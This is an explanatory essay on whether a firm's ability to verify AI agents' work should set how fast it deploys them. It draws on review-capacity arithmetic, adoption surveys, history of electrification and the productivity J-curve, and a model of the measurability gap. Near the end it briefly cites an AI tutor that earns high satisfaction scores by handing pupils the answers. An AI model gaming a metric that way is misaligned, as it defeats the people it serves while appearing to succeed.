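# Should a firm's capacity to verify AI work set the pace at which it deploys AI agents?

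## What would it mean for verification capacity to set the pace?

An AI agent is software that carries out a task over many steps with little instruction along the way. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it. Organisations now use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers, and agents can do this work faster than most organisations can check it. Some economists think that checking has become the limit on what firms gain from AI. If they are right, should a firm deploy agents only as fast as it can check the agents' work?

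The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 patent applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on keeping review within an institution's means, reports the figure and notes that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. An examiner has to read each application, search for earlier inventions and reach a decision, and no office can double its trained examiners in a month. Some applicants probably used ordinary chat tools and not agents, and the link to AI is the trade press's inference, so the case illustrates the strain agents could put on reviewers but doesn't measure it. arXiv, the server where scientists post papers before peer review, has already restricted submissions in response to a similar surge. In 2025 its computer-science section stopped accepting review and position papers that had not passed peer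 review, and in 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month.

A firm that runs its own AI agents decides how much work it takes on, unlike a patent office, whose workload depends on how many applications outsiders file. The firm can start ten agents or ten thousand, so it makes sense to ask what pace it should choose.

### Terms

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that works in a loop, planning how to make progress, acting with its tools, observing the result and repeating. A system that reads an inbox, drafts and sends a reply, detects that it bounced and looks up another address fits this definition, but a chatbot that drafts an email on request does not. The software around the model can include approval checkpoints, where the agent stops until a person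 agrees to the next step.

Verification means establishing that an output or action is correct, safe and what the firm wanted, before it takes effect or soon after. Integration means fitting verified output into the firm's products, processes and responsibilities so that it yields value. A firm can do one well and the other badly. Suppose an agent writes a new billing program. Verification establishes that the program computes invoices correctly. Integration then includes moving the finance team's accounts over, teaching support staff to answer questions about the new invoices, and making someone responsible for the program when it breaks.

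Verification capacity is the amount of agent work an organisation can verify in a given period, using both people and machines, to the depth the work requires. A team that approves a thousand changes a week by glancing at them has the capacity to verify that many only if a glance is all those changes need.

### The capacity constraint

Naito puts the basic relation in one line. Let *V* be the number of outputs that need review in a period, *L* the reviewer time that each one needs at the required depth, and *C* the reviewer time available. Proper review of everything is possible only if

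*V × L ≤ C*

Suppose ten engineers each spend ten hours a week on review, so *C* is 100 hours. If each output takes half an hour to review, the team can verify 200 a week. The firm then adds agents, and the number of outputs rises to 500 a week. Reviewing them all properly would take 250 hours, and the team has 40% of that. It can review 200 outputs properly and let 300 through unread, spend twelve minutes on each output instead of thirty, or do something in between.

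A firm can easily miss the consequences. Suppose one output in twenty contains a serious error and a proper review catches 80% of such errors. With 200 outputs, reviewers read them all, catching eight of the ten errors and missing two. With 500 outputs, reviewers still read only 200, so they catch eight of the 25 errors and 17 get through. The firm sees the same number of errors as before but misses more than eight times as many. Naito makes the same point algebraically: institutions respond to the errors they detect, and the number of undetected errors grows with volume.

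Automated checks can reduce the number of outputs that people must review. If automated tests could settle 60% of those 500 outputs, 200 would remain, which the team could review within its hundred hours. This works only as far as the firm has reason to trust the tests, and some kinds of work are much easier to check automatically than others. Reid and colleagues call software something of an exception, because programs can check much of its output and errors surface quickly. Legal work needs a qualified practitioner to assess it. A long-range plan may have no right answer to check against, and an early mistake compounds through every later step. Naito restricts the argument to fields where no mechanical check can establish correctness and where mistakes do severe harm.

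Better models do not automatically loosen the constraint either. Naito divides the time per item into triage (deciding whether a passage is a fact, an inference, an opinion or a calculation, and therefore which standard applies), judgment (applying the standard) and response (acting on the verdict, such as by writing a reasoned rejection or a software patch). Greater accuracy tends to reduce the time spent on judgment, but largely because reviewers who rarely find errors check less carefully. Response time may even rise, since more acceptable outputs mean more outputs to act on. These effects are inferred rather than measured, and Naito describes the whole inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

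Pace matters when the review load grows. If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year while the firm adds the same number of reviewers each year, the load eventually exceeds capacity. At 30% annual growth, and with capacity otherwise flat, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by 2.6 years, and a one-time 95% cut in the load delays it by 11.4 years. If capacity also compounds, as it might where machines do most of the checking, the outcome depends on which grows faster. This is a forecast for a patent office, which cannot easily refuse applicants, but a firm can choose a policy other than letting agent output compound and hiring reviewers to keep up.

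### Three claims

People who say that verification should set the pace may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The *descriptive* claim is that verification limits the gains firms get from agents. Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue for it in an economic model centred on the gap between what agents can affordably do and what people can affordably check. Murray summarises their view in *Seeing real value from AI*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article, as saying that AI makes work cheap to produce but not cheap to judge. If the claim is right, firms that use agents heavily should have backlogs of unreviewed work, their raw output should rise much faster than the number of products they release, and spending on reviewers or tests should pay better than spending on more agents. It would count against the claim if most agent output turned out to be wrong,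 since the models would then be the limit, or if good, verified work sat unused because nobody had reorganised the business around it.

Surveys of firms offer a little evidence, and it is mixed. In June 2026 the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 41% of businesses with ten or more employees reported no barrier to adopting AI. Those that did report one often named a lack of expertise or cost. Neither barrier is a lack of verification capacity, although a firm without expertise will also struggle to judge an agent's output. The question was also about adopting AI at all, and a firm that can easily buy a tool may still find it hard to trust ten thousand of its outputs.

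The *prudential* claim is that a firm does better, by its own standards, if it keeps deployment within its verification capacity. Murray draws this advice from the same research, saying that companies should "scale automation only as fast as it can be trusted." The advice does not follow from the descriptive claim alone. A firm whose agents write variants of an advertisement may lose almost nothing from a bad one and could sensibly release them unread, but a firm whose agents pay invoices could lose a year's savings in one transfer. Whether a firm should wait depends on how much harm undetected errors would do, how long it has to undo them, and what it gives up by waiting, including what it would have learned from use and any ground it loses to competitors. The best evidence would come from comparing similar firms that deployed at different speeds relative to their capacity to check. Murray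 reports competitive pressure as a reason why firms deploy before checking, but that doesn't show that those firms end up worse off.

The *policy* claim is that someone should hold firms to the limit because other people bear part of the harm, which firms therefore leave out of their decisions. Economists call such a harm an externality. Catalini, Hui and Wu worry that unverified output passes into the wider economy, where others treat it as reliable. Reid and colleagues add failures that arise when different organisations' agents interact, which no single organisation's controls can address. Supporting the policy claim would require knowing who bears the losses when unverified work goes wrong, how far liability and insurance already make the firm cover those losses, and whether a regulator could observe a firm's verification capacity well enough to enforce the limit.

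If the prudential claim held for every firm, and every firm knew it, self-interest would keep most deployment within firms' capacity to verify, and a regulator would have little to add. A binding limit, as in the policy claim, is most needed where the prudential claim fails because a firm profits from deploying fast while its customers or neighbours bear the harm from errors. Someone can also accept the first two claims and still reject a binding limit. Catalini seems close to this position, recommending that governments shape incentives and invest in tools for monitoring AI outputs, with less emphasis on slowing development. The failures that Reid and colleagues describe strengthen the case for some rule from outside the firm. But a separate limit on each firm would not prevent them, because a firm could verify every action of its own agents and still take part in a failure that arises between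 its agents and someone else's.

### How widely firms use agents

The best current figures for the United States come from the Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that charts the Bureau's data, shows that the share of all US businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026. Larger firms are more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six latest surveys and got 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees and 23.3% for those with one to four.

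These numbers are not comparable with older ones. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions", and the new wording accounts for much of the apparent jump since mid-2025. From 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the form refers to "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", which may make the figures hard to compare over time again.

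Most of this use is shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, found that 57% of firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to assist with tasks people were already doing. In Britain, the ONS found that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023, but only 10% of those users described their use as extensive. Surveys of senior executives give much higher adoption figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms used AI, though nine in ten executives reported no effect so far on productivity or employment.

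Official figures on agents are scarce. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, published in 2026, found that 16% of businesses used AI and 7% of those used agents, or about one business in ninety overall. That share has probably risen since the fieldwork. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* cites an industry survey with much higher figures, in which about two in ten organisations, and 31% of larger enterprises, were scaling up coding agents. Nearly nine in ten respondents to that survey used AI regularly, so its sample was clearly keener on AI than the government's. On any of these figures, only a minority of firms, many of them large or in software, have too much agent work to verify today.

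Agents' abilities have grown faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, often 50%. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. It also reports that the models still do worse than people on work that calls for judgment.

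METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that time horizons are measured mostly on self-contained software tasks with clear criteria that a computer can score, and that agents do worse on messier work. A firm lacks that scoring. If an agent succeeds on half of its week-long tasks, the firm receives about as many failures as successes, and it benefits only if it can tell them apart. The firm can still learn something about which jobs to hand over. On tasks near the time horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, METR found that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

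Agents show more modest results on real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, and fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from benchmarks. For the length of task that agents can complete with 80% reliability, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison depends on converting one benchmark score into another, and Naam acknowledges the objection that some internal tasks may have been impossible. Even so, a firm planning its review staff would be unwise to assume that agents are as reliable on its own work as they are on a benchmark.

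### Deployment and development

Pace here refers to deployment, meaning how much work organisations hand to agents and how much authority they give them. How fast laboratories develop new models is a separate question, with its own debate about pauses and safety thresholds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns development. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises its central estimate: capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Meanwhile, the share of US businesses using AI rose by about seven percentage points over the eleven months to early October 2026.

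Either pace can change without the other. A firm can keep its agents on the same narrow job through three generations of models, or give last year's model full access to its accounts. New models still affect the constraint, because they change how many outputs a firm can generate, how many are wrong and how hard the errors are to spot.

The laboratories that build AI agents also use them heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described researchers running several coding agents at once, on tasks that could take a skilled person a few days, while people still judged which ideas and results to pursue. When those agents produce more than the researchers can check, OpenAI faces the same constraint as a bank or an insurer.

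## What do earlier technologies show about the lag between invention and gain?

New technologies have often taken decades to raise productivity, the amount of output a firm or an economy gets from its inputs. Economists usually attribute the delay to complements, the other changes a firm has to make before it benefits from the technology, such as training staff and redesigning work. The capacity to verify what AI agents do could be one of these complements. History provides weaker evidence on whether it is the most important one, because firms did not have to check whether an electric motor's output was correct.

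### Absorptive capacity

*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. A firm can have only part of this ability. For example, its engineers may spot and understand a useful technique, but the factory never adopts it because nobody in production can follow their explanation.

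A firm's ability to learn depends on what it already knows. Cohen and Levinthal draw on memory research suggesting that people learn new things by linking them to concepts they already hold. In one study they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who began with LISP. Firms also build on what they know, but their employees must share that knowledge with each other. A firm can rely on "gatekeepers" who follow outside developments and translate them for colleagues, but the colleagues need enough background to understand the translation.

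A firm might try to buy this capacity by hiring experts, paying consultants or acquiring another company. Cohen and Levinthal think this has limited effect when the knowledge has to fit the firm's other activities. Newcomers know their field but not the firm's routines, its unusual needs or who can help with which problem. Much of that is unwritten, and people learn it only by working there. An insurer that hires AI engineers may still have nobody who knows both the mistakes agents tend to make and which policy clauses lead to disputes.

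Verification overlaps somewhat with the first part of absorptive capacity, since a firm that can't tell good output from bad can't recognise its value. However, Cohen and Levinthal were mainly concerned with outside knowledge that is valuable but hard to understand, while an agent's report can be easy to understand and still be wrong.

The theory also gives firms a reason not to wait. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, which they call "lockout". Without related knowledge, it misses the signs that the field has become important, and the longer it waits, the more it costs to learn. A firm that holds back from agents until it can verify their work could be locked out in this way, because people learn what to look for partly by using them. Cohen and Levinthal note that slow firms can survive for a long time where competition is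 weak, though apparently not in industries such as semiconductors. All this favours starting early, but not necessarily at a large scale, since a firm can learn a lot from ten agents.

### Factory electrification

Some technologies need complements across the whole economy. In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea of a general-purpose technology, which many industries use, which keeps improving and which leads its users to innovate. They wrote that most such technologies open up opportunities "rather than offering complete, final solutions" (quoted in David and Wright, 2003, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*). When the technology improves, research in the industries that use it becomes more productive. Cheaper chips, for example, make it worth designing new products around them.

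Factory electrification is the standard example. Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machinery about two years later, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* By 1900, they still supplied less than 5% of mechanical drive power in American factories. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, examines this delay, and David and Wright extended the account. Electricity supplied just over half the power in US manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

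In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried the power from the shaft to the machines. Many owners who bought electric motors kept the shafts and belts, using a system called group drive in which each motor turned a section of shafting and powered a cluster of machines. The bigger gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order materials passed through them. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant. Devine (1983) concludes in *From Shafts to Wires* that the energy saved mattered less than the extra output from the same capital and labour.

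Total factor productivity in US manufacturing, meaning output relative to all inputs combined, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew by more than 5% a year. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which points to a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

Reorganisation was only part of that cause. Old steam-powered plants still worked, so replacing them often didn't pay. Electricity became much cheaper only after 1914, as large regional utilities grew. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade before. David and Wright attribute the surge to these changes coming together at a time of high investment. Some causes of the forty-year lag therefore apply poorly to AI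 agents, which a firm can deploy without replacing its buildings.

Verification did not hold up electrification either, since a foreman could see whether a motor was turning the lathe. The history is good evidence that large gains can be delayed until firms reorganise, but it does not particularly suggest that the change they need is in how they check work.

### The productivity J-curve

Part of the lag may come from how economists measure productivity. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) model firms' investment in things that standard accounts don't record as assets, such as new processes and trained staff. Syverson explains the mechanism in an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation. If a firm pays employees to put up an office building, the accounts count the building as output, but if it pays them to redesign the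 organisation, the accounts record only the cost.

Suppose a firm with 100 employees spends $10 million a year on inputs and sells $10 million of goods. For two years it takes ten employees off production to redesign its work around a new technology, and its annual sales fall to $9 million. The redesign creates an asset worth the $2 million of goods those employees would otherwise have made, but the asset appears nowhere in the firm's accounts. The employees then return to production, and the new processes lift annual sales to $11 million. Suppose also that a fair charge for using the asset, covering wear and a return on the investment, is $0.5 million a year.

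| Stage | Goods sold | Unrecorded asset built | Recorded inputs | Unrecorded input | Measured productivity | Productivity with everything counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10m | 0 | $10m | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Redesign (each of two years) | $9m | $1m | $10m | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Afterwards | $11m | 0 | $10m | $0.5m | 1.10 | 1.05 |

Measured productivity first falls by 10%, even though the firm's total output is unchanged if the redesign is counted. It then rises by 22%, from 0.90 to 1.10, when the true improvement is about 5%. On a graph, the fall and rise look roughly like a J.

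Official figures can understate productivity by a wide margin and for a long time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official level if unrecorded investment related to computer hardware and software were counted. Syverson adds that, for some earlier technologies, the understatement could last well over a decade.

A firm that builds verification capacity would probably show the same dip. Writing automated tests, setting up logs of what agents do and training reviewers take people away from current production. A competitor that had its people run more agents instead would look more productive at first, even if undetected errors were accumulating. Managers judged on this year's output therefore have a reason to spend too little on checking.

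But the J-curve doesn't show that such spending pays off, because the later rise in the table is an assumption. If the ten employees had wasted their two years, measured productivity would also have fallen to 0.90, so a firm can't tell from a dip alone whether it is investing or failing.

National statistics don't yet show clearly where AI is on the curve. US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. In the Economic Innovation Group paper, Syverson doubts that AI alone started the acceleration, because investment in AI was still small then. Productivity growth picked up more in sectors that used more AI, but the relationship is weak enough that chance could explain it.

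### Broad diffusion and costly errors

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies the idea of general-purpose technologies to competition between countries. He argues that the lasting advantage from such a technology goes to the country that spreads it most widely through its economy. That spread takes decades and depends more on a broad supply of ordinary engineers than on a few outstanding scientists. Ding's argument differs from a common view that a country gets ahead by dominating a new industry while profits are high. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial economy. Ding attributes this to the wide American adoption of machine tools and interchangeable parts, and to the training of many mechanical engineers.

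The argument rests on a few historical cases, and countries differ in many ways besides their engineers. If the argument is right, a country's gains from AI will depend heavily on people in ordinary firms who can adapt agents to local work. Those people would also do much of the verification, but the argument is about all the skills they need and doesn't show that verification is the scarce one.

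The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closer to the question of verification in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to proceed only as fast as people and institutions can change, and even more slowly where errors are costly, because organisations need evidence that a system is safe in actual use. They point out that many high-stakes predictions about people, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend, still rely on decades-old statistical methods.

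One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the health-records company Epic. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting what doctors already suspected.

On this account, verification slows adoption because evidence of safety takes time to gather. It also implies that the lag should vary by task, with long delays in intensive care and short ones in advertising. But hospitals were using the sepsis tool before outside researchers found how many cases it missed, so organisations don't always wait for this evidence, even when the harm from errors gives them good reason to.

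### Evidence from firms that use AI

The most detailed evidence of a J-curve for AI comes from US manufacturing. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a mandatory Census Bureau survey of factories for 2021 and a separate dataset on about 55,000 manufacturing firms. The survey covered uses such as machine vision, which inspects products with cameras, and AI for scheduling and maintenance. The survey predates ChatGPT and today's agents.

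The researchers built an index of how heavily each plant used AI. Plants one standard deviation higher on the index had 1.33% lower total factor productivity than otherwise similar plants. That comparison can't fully separate the effect of AI from other differences between plants, so the researchers also tried an indirect method. Plants whose managers did not report a lack of AI expertise as a barrier used more AI. If those answers are related to productivity only through AI use, they can be used to isolate its effect. This method gave a loss of about 44%.

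The 44% figure applies only to plants that would not have adopted AI without the expertise. These plants made up about 3% of the sample and were less likely than average to be highly digitalised. The figure also depends on the assumption about managers' answers, which the researchers could partly test but not prove. A third method, which followed the same firms from 2012 to 2017, gave a loss of about 2%. All three methods show that productivity fell at first. For a typical plant, a loss of 1% or 2% is much more plausible than one of 44%.

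Measurement problems don't fully explain these losses. McElheran and colleagues found that plants using AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff, all signs that production was being disrupted. In the earlier example, the remaining ninety employees would have made less than $9 million of goods, and productivity would have fallen even with the redesign counted.

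Plants at least 25 years old fared worst. After adopting AI, they dropped some of the management practices that had made them productive, especially having front-line workers review performance figures and sharing production targets with the whole workforce. McElheran and colleagues calculate that the decline in management practices could explain about half of the older plants' losses, although they took their estimate of what the practices are worth from other studies.

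Such practices help a factory notice when something is going wrong. The older plants may therefore have lost productivity partly because they weakened their checking just as they introduced an unfamiliar system. McElheran and colleagues interpret the result more broadly, as a loss of accumulated know-how, and their data can't distinguish between the two explanations. The result is still the closest this research comes to evidence about verification.

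Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still operating in 2021 grew faster over those four years in sales, employment and labour productivity, and younger firms gained more. This growth fits the upward part of a J-curve, but the data don't show when the average adopter broke even. The results also leave out firms that closed, so a firm that expects the dip to end by itself is relying on an average of survivors.

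Newer evidence is more favourable. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) measured AI investment by the share of employees with AI skills, including generative and agentic AI. It found that this investment went with faster productivity growth in recent years but not over the previous decade. *Fact of the Week* (Long, 2026) reports that, over the six years from 2018 to 2024, total factor productivity grew 7.5 percentage points more at firms whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster, and sales per worker grew 6.2 points more. Babina writes in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that the data cover US public firms over 15 years and that the gains built up over several years.

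Babina and colleagues trace the gains to organisation capital, the durable knowledge built into a firm's systems and processes. Using workers' job descriptions, they classified 58% of AI jobs and 31% of other jobs as building organisation capital. The productivity gains came from the AI jobs in that group. An AI specialist who turns a firm's undocumented pricing rules into a system that every branch can use would be building organisation capital, while one who automates a single report probably would not.

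This fits Cohen and Levinthal's view that a firm has to develop much of the relevant knowledge itself, even when it hires people to do so. But the gains were especially large at firms that began with less organisation capital, whereas on a simple reading of absorptive capacity, firms that already knew more should have gained more. Perhaps a firm with few established systems has more to gain and less to dismantle, which would also match the trouble older factories had.

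The timing also has two possible explanations. Years of investment may be paying off, as the J-curve predicts, or AI may have become more useful after 2018. Only the first would give a firm reason to expect a long wait after adopting agents. The results concern hiring, not how many agents a firm runs or how well it checks them, and firms that hire AI specialists may be improving in other ways.

### How much carries over to AI agents

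The research gives good reason to think that AI produces gains only alongside other changes, but much weaker reason to single out verification. Electrification was delayed until power was cheap and new factories were built, and older manufacturers lost management practices they had relied on. In survey responses from about 28,500 plants, managers most often named cost and the lack of a suitable use as barriers to AI, followed by a lack of expertise (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*). More reviewers would not help a plant that had no use for AI.

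Verification also differs from most of these complements because much of it has to be repeated. A factory that has moved its machines can benefit from the new layout for years, but a person who reviews an agent's work has to start again with the next output. Firms can build some verification capacity as a lasting asset, such as a set of automated tests, and the J-curve is a reasonable guide for that part. Where each item takes hours of human attention to check, verification is an ongoing expense that grows with output, and waiting won't eliminate it.

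There are good reasons to expect a shorter lag with AI. Unlike a dynamo, an agent can help a firm reorganise around it by writing the software that connects it to older systems, documenting existing processes and drafting training material. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, expects bottleneck tasks to delay gains in the national figures, but thinks that reorganisation, training and better tools will make them show up fairly soon. According to Census Bureau figures, AI is also spreading through US businesses faster than electric motors spread through factories, though much of its use so far is shallow.

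AI may also change absorptive capacity. Pedota argues in *Minds and machines* (2026) that research on the subject has assumed that only people learn on a firm's behalf, whereas AI can now find patterns in data and pass them on. This could help a firm acquire expertise it lacks. But Pedota also finds that firms need their own technical and organisational knowledge to use AI well, and the experts interviewed for the study came from eight "AI-first" firms, which probably had that knowledge already.

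An agent that helps install other agents also creates more work to check. If it rewrites a firm's billing process, someone has to verify that the new process is correct, because an error would affect every later invoice. Agents could therefore shorten most of the old delays but not the delay from verification, which would then account for more of the remaining lag. How much more depends on how much of the checking agents can take over.

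## How can limited verification cap the gains from cheap output?

Suppose a software team submits 50 changes a week for review. Each review takes 40 minutes, and the reviewers have 40 hours a week between them, enough for 60 reviews. The team then adopts agents, and submissions double to 100 a week. If the reviewers keep checking every change to the same depth, they finish 60 a week and the backlog grows by 40. Submissions have doubled, but the team completes only 20% more reviews, and after ten weeks 400 changes are waiting.

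To avoid the backlog, the team would have to let 40% of the changes through unreviewed or cut each review to 24 minutes. The shortfall would be larger if agents' changes took longer to review. At an hour each, 100 changes would need 100 hours of review, three times the original load.

### Delays before the limit

Comparing workload with capacity shows whether a team can keep up on average, but not how long each change waits. In the simplest queueing model, one reviewer handles changes in order, the changes arrive at random, and review times vary widely around their average. The average wait is then the review time multiplied by the busy share of the reviewer's time and divided by the idle share. With 40-minute reviews and a 40-hour week, this gives:

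| Changes submitted per week | Share of review time in use | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 40 minutes |
| 50 | 83% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 6 hours |
| 57 | 95% | 12 hours 40 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 39 hours 20 minutes |

These are working hours, so at 59 changes a week the average change waits about a week, even though the reviewer can still keep up. Going from 50 changes a week to 57 raises output by 14% but nearly quadruples the wait.

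Waits rise this steeply because reviewers can't save up idle time from a quiet day and use it on a busy one. At 50 submissions a week, the team has room for ten more, so it clears a burst of ten extra submissions in about a week. At 57, it has room for three more, and the same burst takes more than three weeks. If every review took exactly 40 minutes instead of varying, the waits would halve but still climb just as sharply near the limit.

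Congestion also changes how much checking seems worthwhile. *Queue & AI* (2026), a paper on how faster tasks can slow down a workflow, models how each minute of review delays the tasks waiting behind it. In the example above, adding one minute to every review lengthens the average wait by about three minutes when the team receives 30 changes a week, and by about 40 minutes when it receives 50. Longer reviews lengthen the queue, so each further minute of review delays more changes. A busy team therefore has a reason to check each change less carefully, even if the changes contain as many errors as before.

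### Moving people from writing to reviewing

The limit of 60 reviews depends on how the team divides its time. Suppose each change used to take four hours to write, and the team spent 200 hours a week writing. If agents did all the writing and every writer became a reviewer, the team would have 240 hours for review and could check 360 changes a week, about seven times its original output. If properly reviewing an agent's change took two hours, the team could check 120. Verification would still cap the gain, but well above 20%. In practice, the team would spend some of those hours instructing the agents, and some good programmers are poor reviewers.

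Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, simulates software teams that face this choice. The simulated developers first spend time communicating with one another, then monitoring agents, reviewing proposals to change the software's overall design and helping agents that get stuck. They write code and fix bugs only in the time left over.

A team can run only as many supervised agents as its developers have time to monitor. Suppose a developer has 70 hours left in a two-week period after communicating with colleagues, and each agent takes seven hours to monitor. Ten agents would take up all 70 hours, leaving no time for other work. Hiring raises the limit less than proportionally, because each new developer adds to the time that all the others spend on communication.

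Herbold searched for the cheapest team in 432 scenarios. Teams with highly capable agents usually cost less than teams of people alone and could deliver features at speeds people alone could not reach. Less capable agents offered no consistent saving, since they needed more supervision and introduced more bugs. With the cheapest and most capable agents, developers in the best teams spent about 90% of their coding time fixing bugs. These results depend on the rates and prices Herbold assumed, but they suggest a firm can gain a lot from agents even when supervision takes much of its staff's time.

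### The measurability gap

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies a similar argument to the whole economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The paper's model compares two costs for every task.

The *cost to automate* a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge, so it falls as either of these grows. Using an agent makes sense when this cost is lower than the wage of a person who could do the task.

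The *cost to verify* is an expert's wage, multiplied by the time until the quality of the result is clear and divided by the expert's experience. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, while an investor in start-ups may wait years to learn whether a decision was sound. In the model, this delay adds to the cost because the verifier stays responsible until the outcome is known. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome. Verification is affordable when it costs less than the firm's *verification budget*, the most the firm would pay to check the task.

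Catalini and colleagues use these costs to divide work into four zones. The examples and numbers below are illustrative and describe an economy with 100 tasks.

| Zone | Can agents do it affordably? | Can people verify it affordably? | Possible example | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | Writing a short program that has clear tests | 40 |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | Drafting a ten-year corporate strategy | 30 |
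| Human Artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe | 20 |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | Winning a community's trust over many years | 10 |

Agents can affordably do 70 of these 100 tasks, and people can affordably verify 60. The *measurability gap* is the difference, or 10% of all tasks. The *verifiable share* is the 40% that agents can do and people can verify. In the model, only this part of agents' work adds to output. If computing became so cheap that agents could do all 100 tasks, their useful output would rise from 40 to 60 tasks. Further progress in AI would add nothing until verification became cheaper or firms became willing to spend more on it.

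The gap can mislead because it is a net figure. Agents can do 30 tasks that nobody can affordably check, but the gap here is only 10% because it subtracts the 20 tasks in the Human Artisan zone. Being able to check a plumber's repair doesn't make an agent's strategy any safer. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the tasks in the Runaway Risk zone as the source of danger. A firm applying the model to its own work should count those tasks directly.

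Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen. More computing power keeps lowering the cost to automate, and records of experts' checks give agents new training data, while automating junior work removes some of the practice that produces experts. They explain these mechanisms but don't estimate their size, so the paper can't show how large the gap is today or how fast it is growing. They do note that the first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code, whose output people can check in seconds. That fits the model, but these products may also have come first because they were what early systems did best.

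### Why a firm might release unverified work

Firms can still deploy more agents when their verified output is capped. Catalini and colleagues argue that releasing unverified work often becomes rational for the firm, even when it leaves society worse off.

Suppose an agent's output is worth $100 if it is correct, the agent is right 95% of the time, and each undetected error causes $3,000 of harm. A check costs $40 and catches 80% of errors. Without the check, the firm loses an average of $55 per output, because the expected harm of $150 exceeds the expected benefit of $95. With the check, it gains an average of $25 per output.

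If the firm bears only a tenth of the harm, and its customers and others bear the rest, an error costs the firm $300. It then earns $80 by releasing the output unread and $52 by checking it first. It would check only if it bore at least a third of the harm.

Catalini and colleagues call the harm that firms leave out of this calculation a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the output looks sound until the damage appears. One of their examples is an AI tutor that earns high satisfaction scores by giving pupils the answers. They calculate the total as:

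*externality = (1 − alignment) × unverified share of agent work × amount of agent work*

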